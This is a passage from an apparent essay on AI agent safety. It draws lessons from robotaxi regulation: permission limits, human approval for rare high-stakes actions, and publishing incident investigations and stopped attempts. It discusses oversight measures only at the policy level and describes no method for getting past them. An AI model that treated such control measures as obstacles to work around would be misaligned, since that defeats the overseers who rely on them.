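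Limits on permissions also carry over, since they reduce the harm an agent can do even if its developer has misjudged its behaviour. They work best for an agent with a narrow job, such as handling refunds, and worst for a model whose weights anyone can download. Human approval is worth keeping for rare, important actions, provided somebody measures how often approvers catch bad actions.

Incident investigation may matter more for AI models than for cars. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident rather than by overall statistics, though he doesn't think this is ideal from a purely utilitarian point of view. AI models have no overall statistics comparable to Waymo's, so a single well-documented failure may be some of the best evidence available. OpenAI's guidelines call for publishing the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Also publishing the attempts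 that safeguards stopped would give outsiders many more cases to learn from before anyone got hurt.
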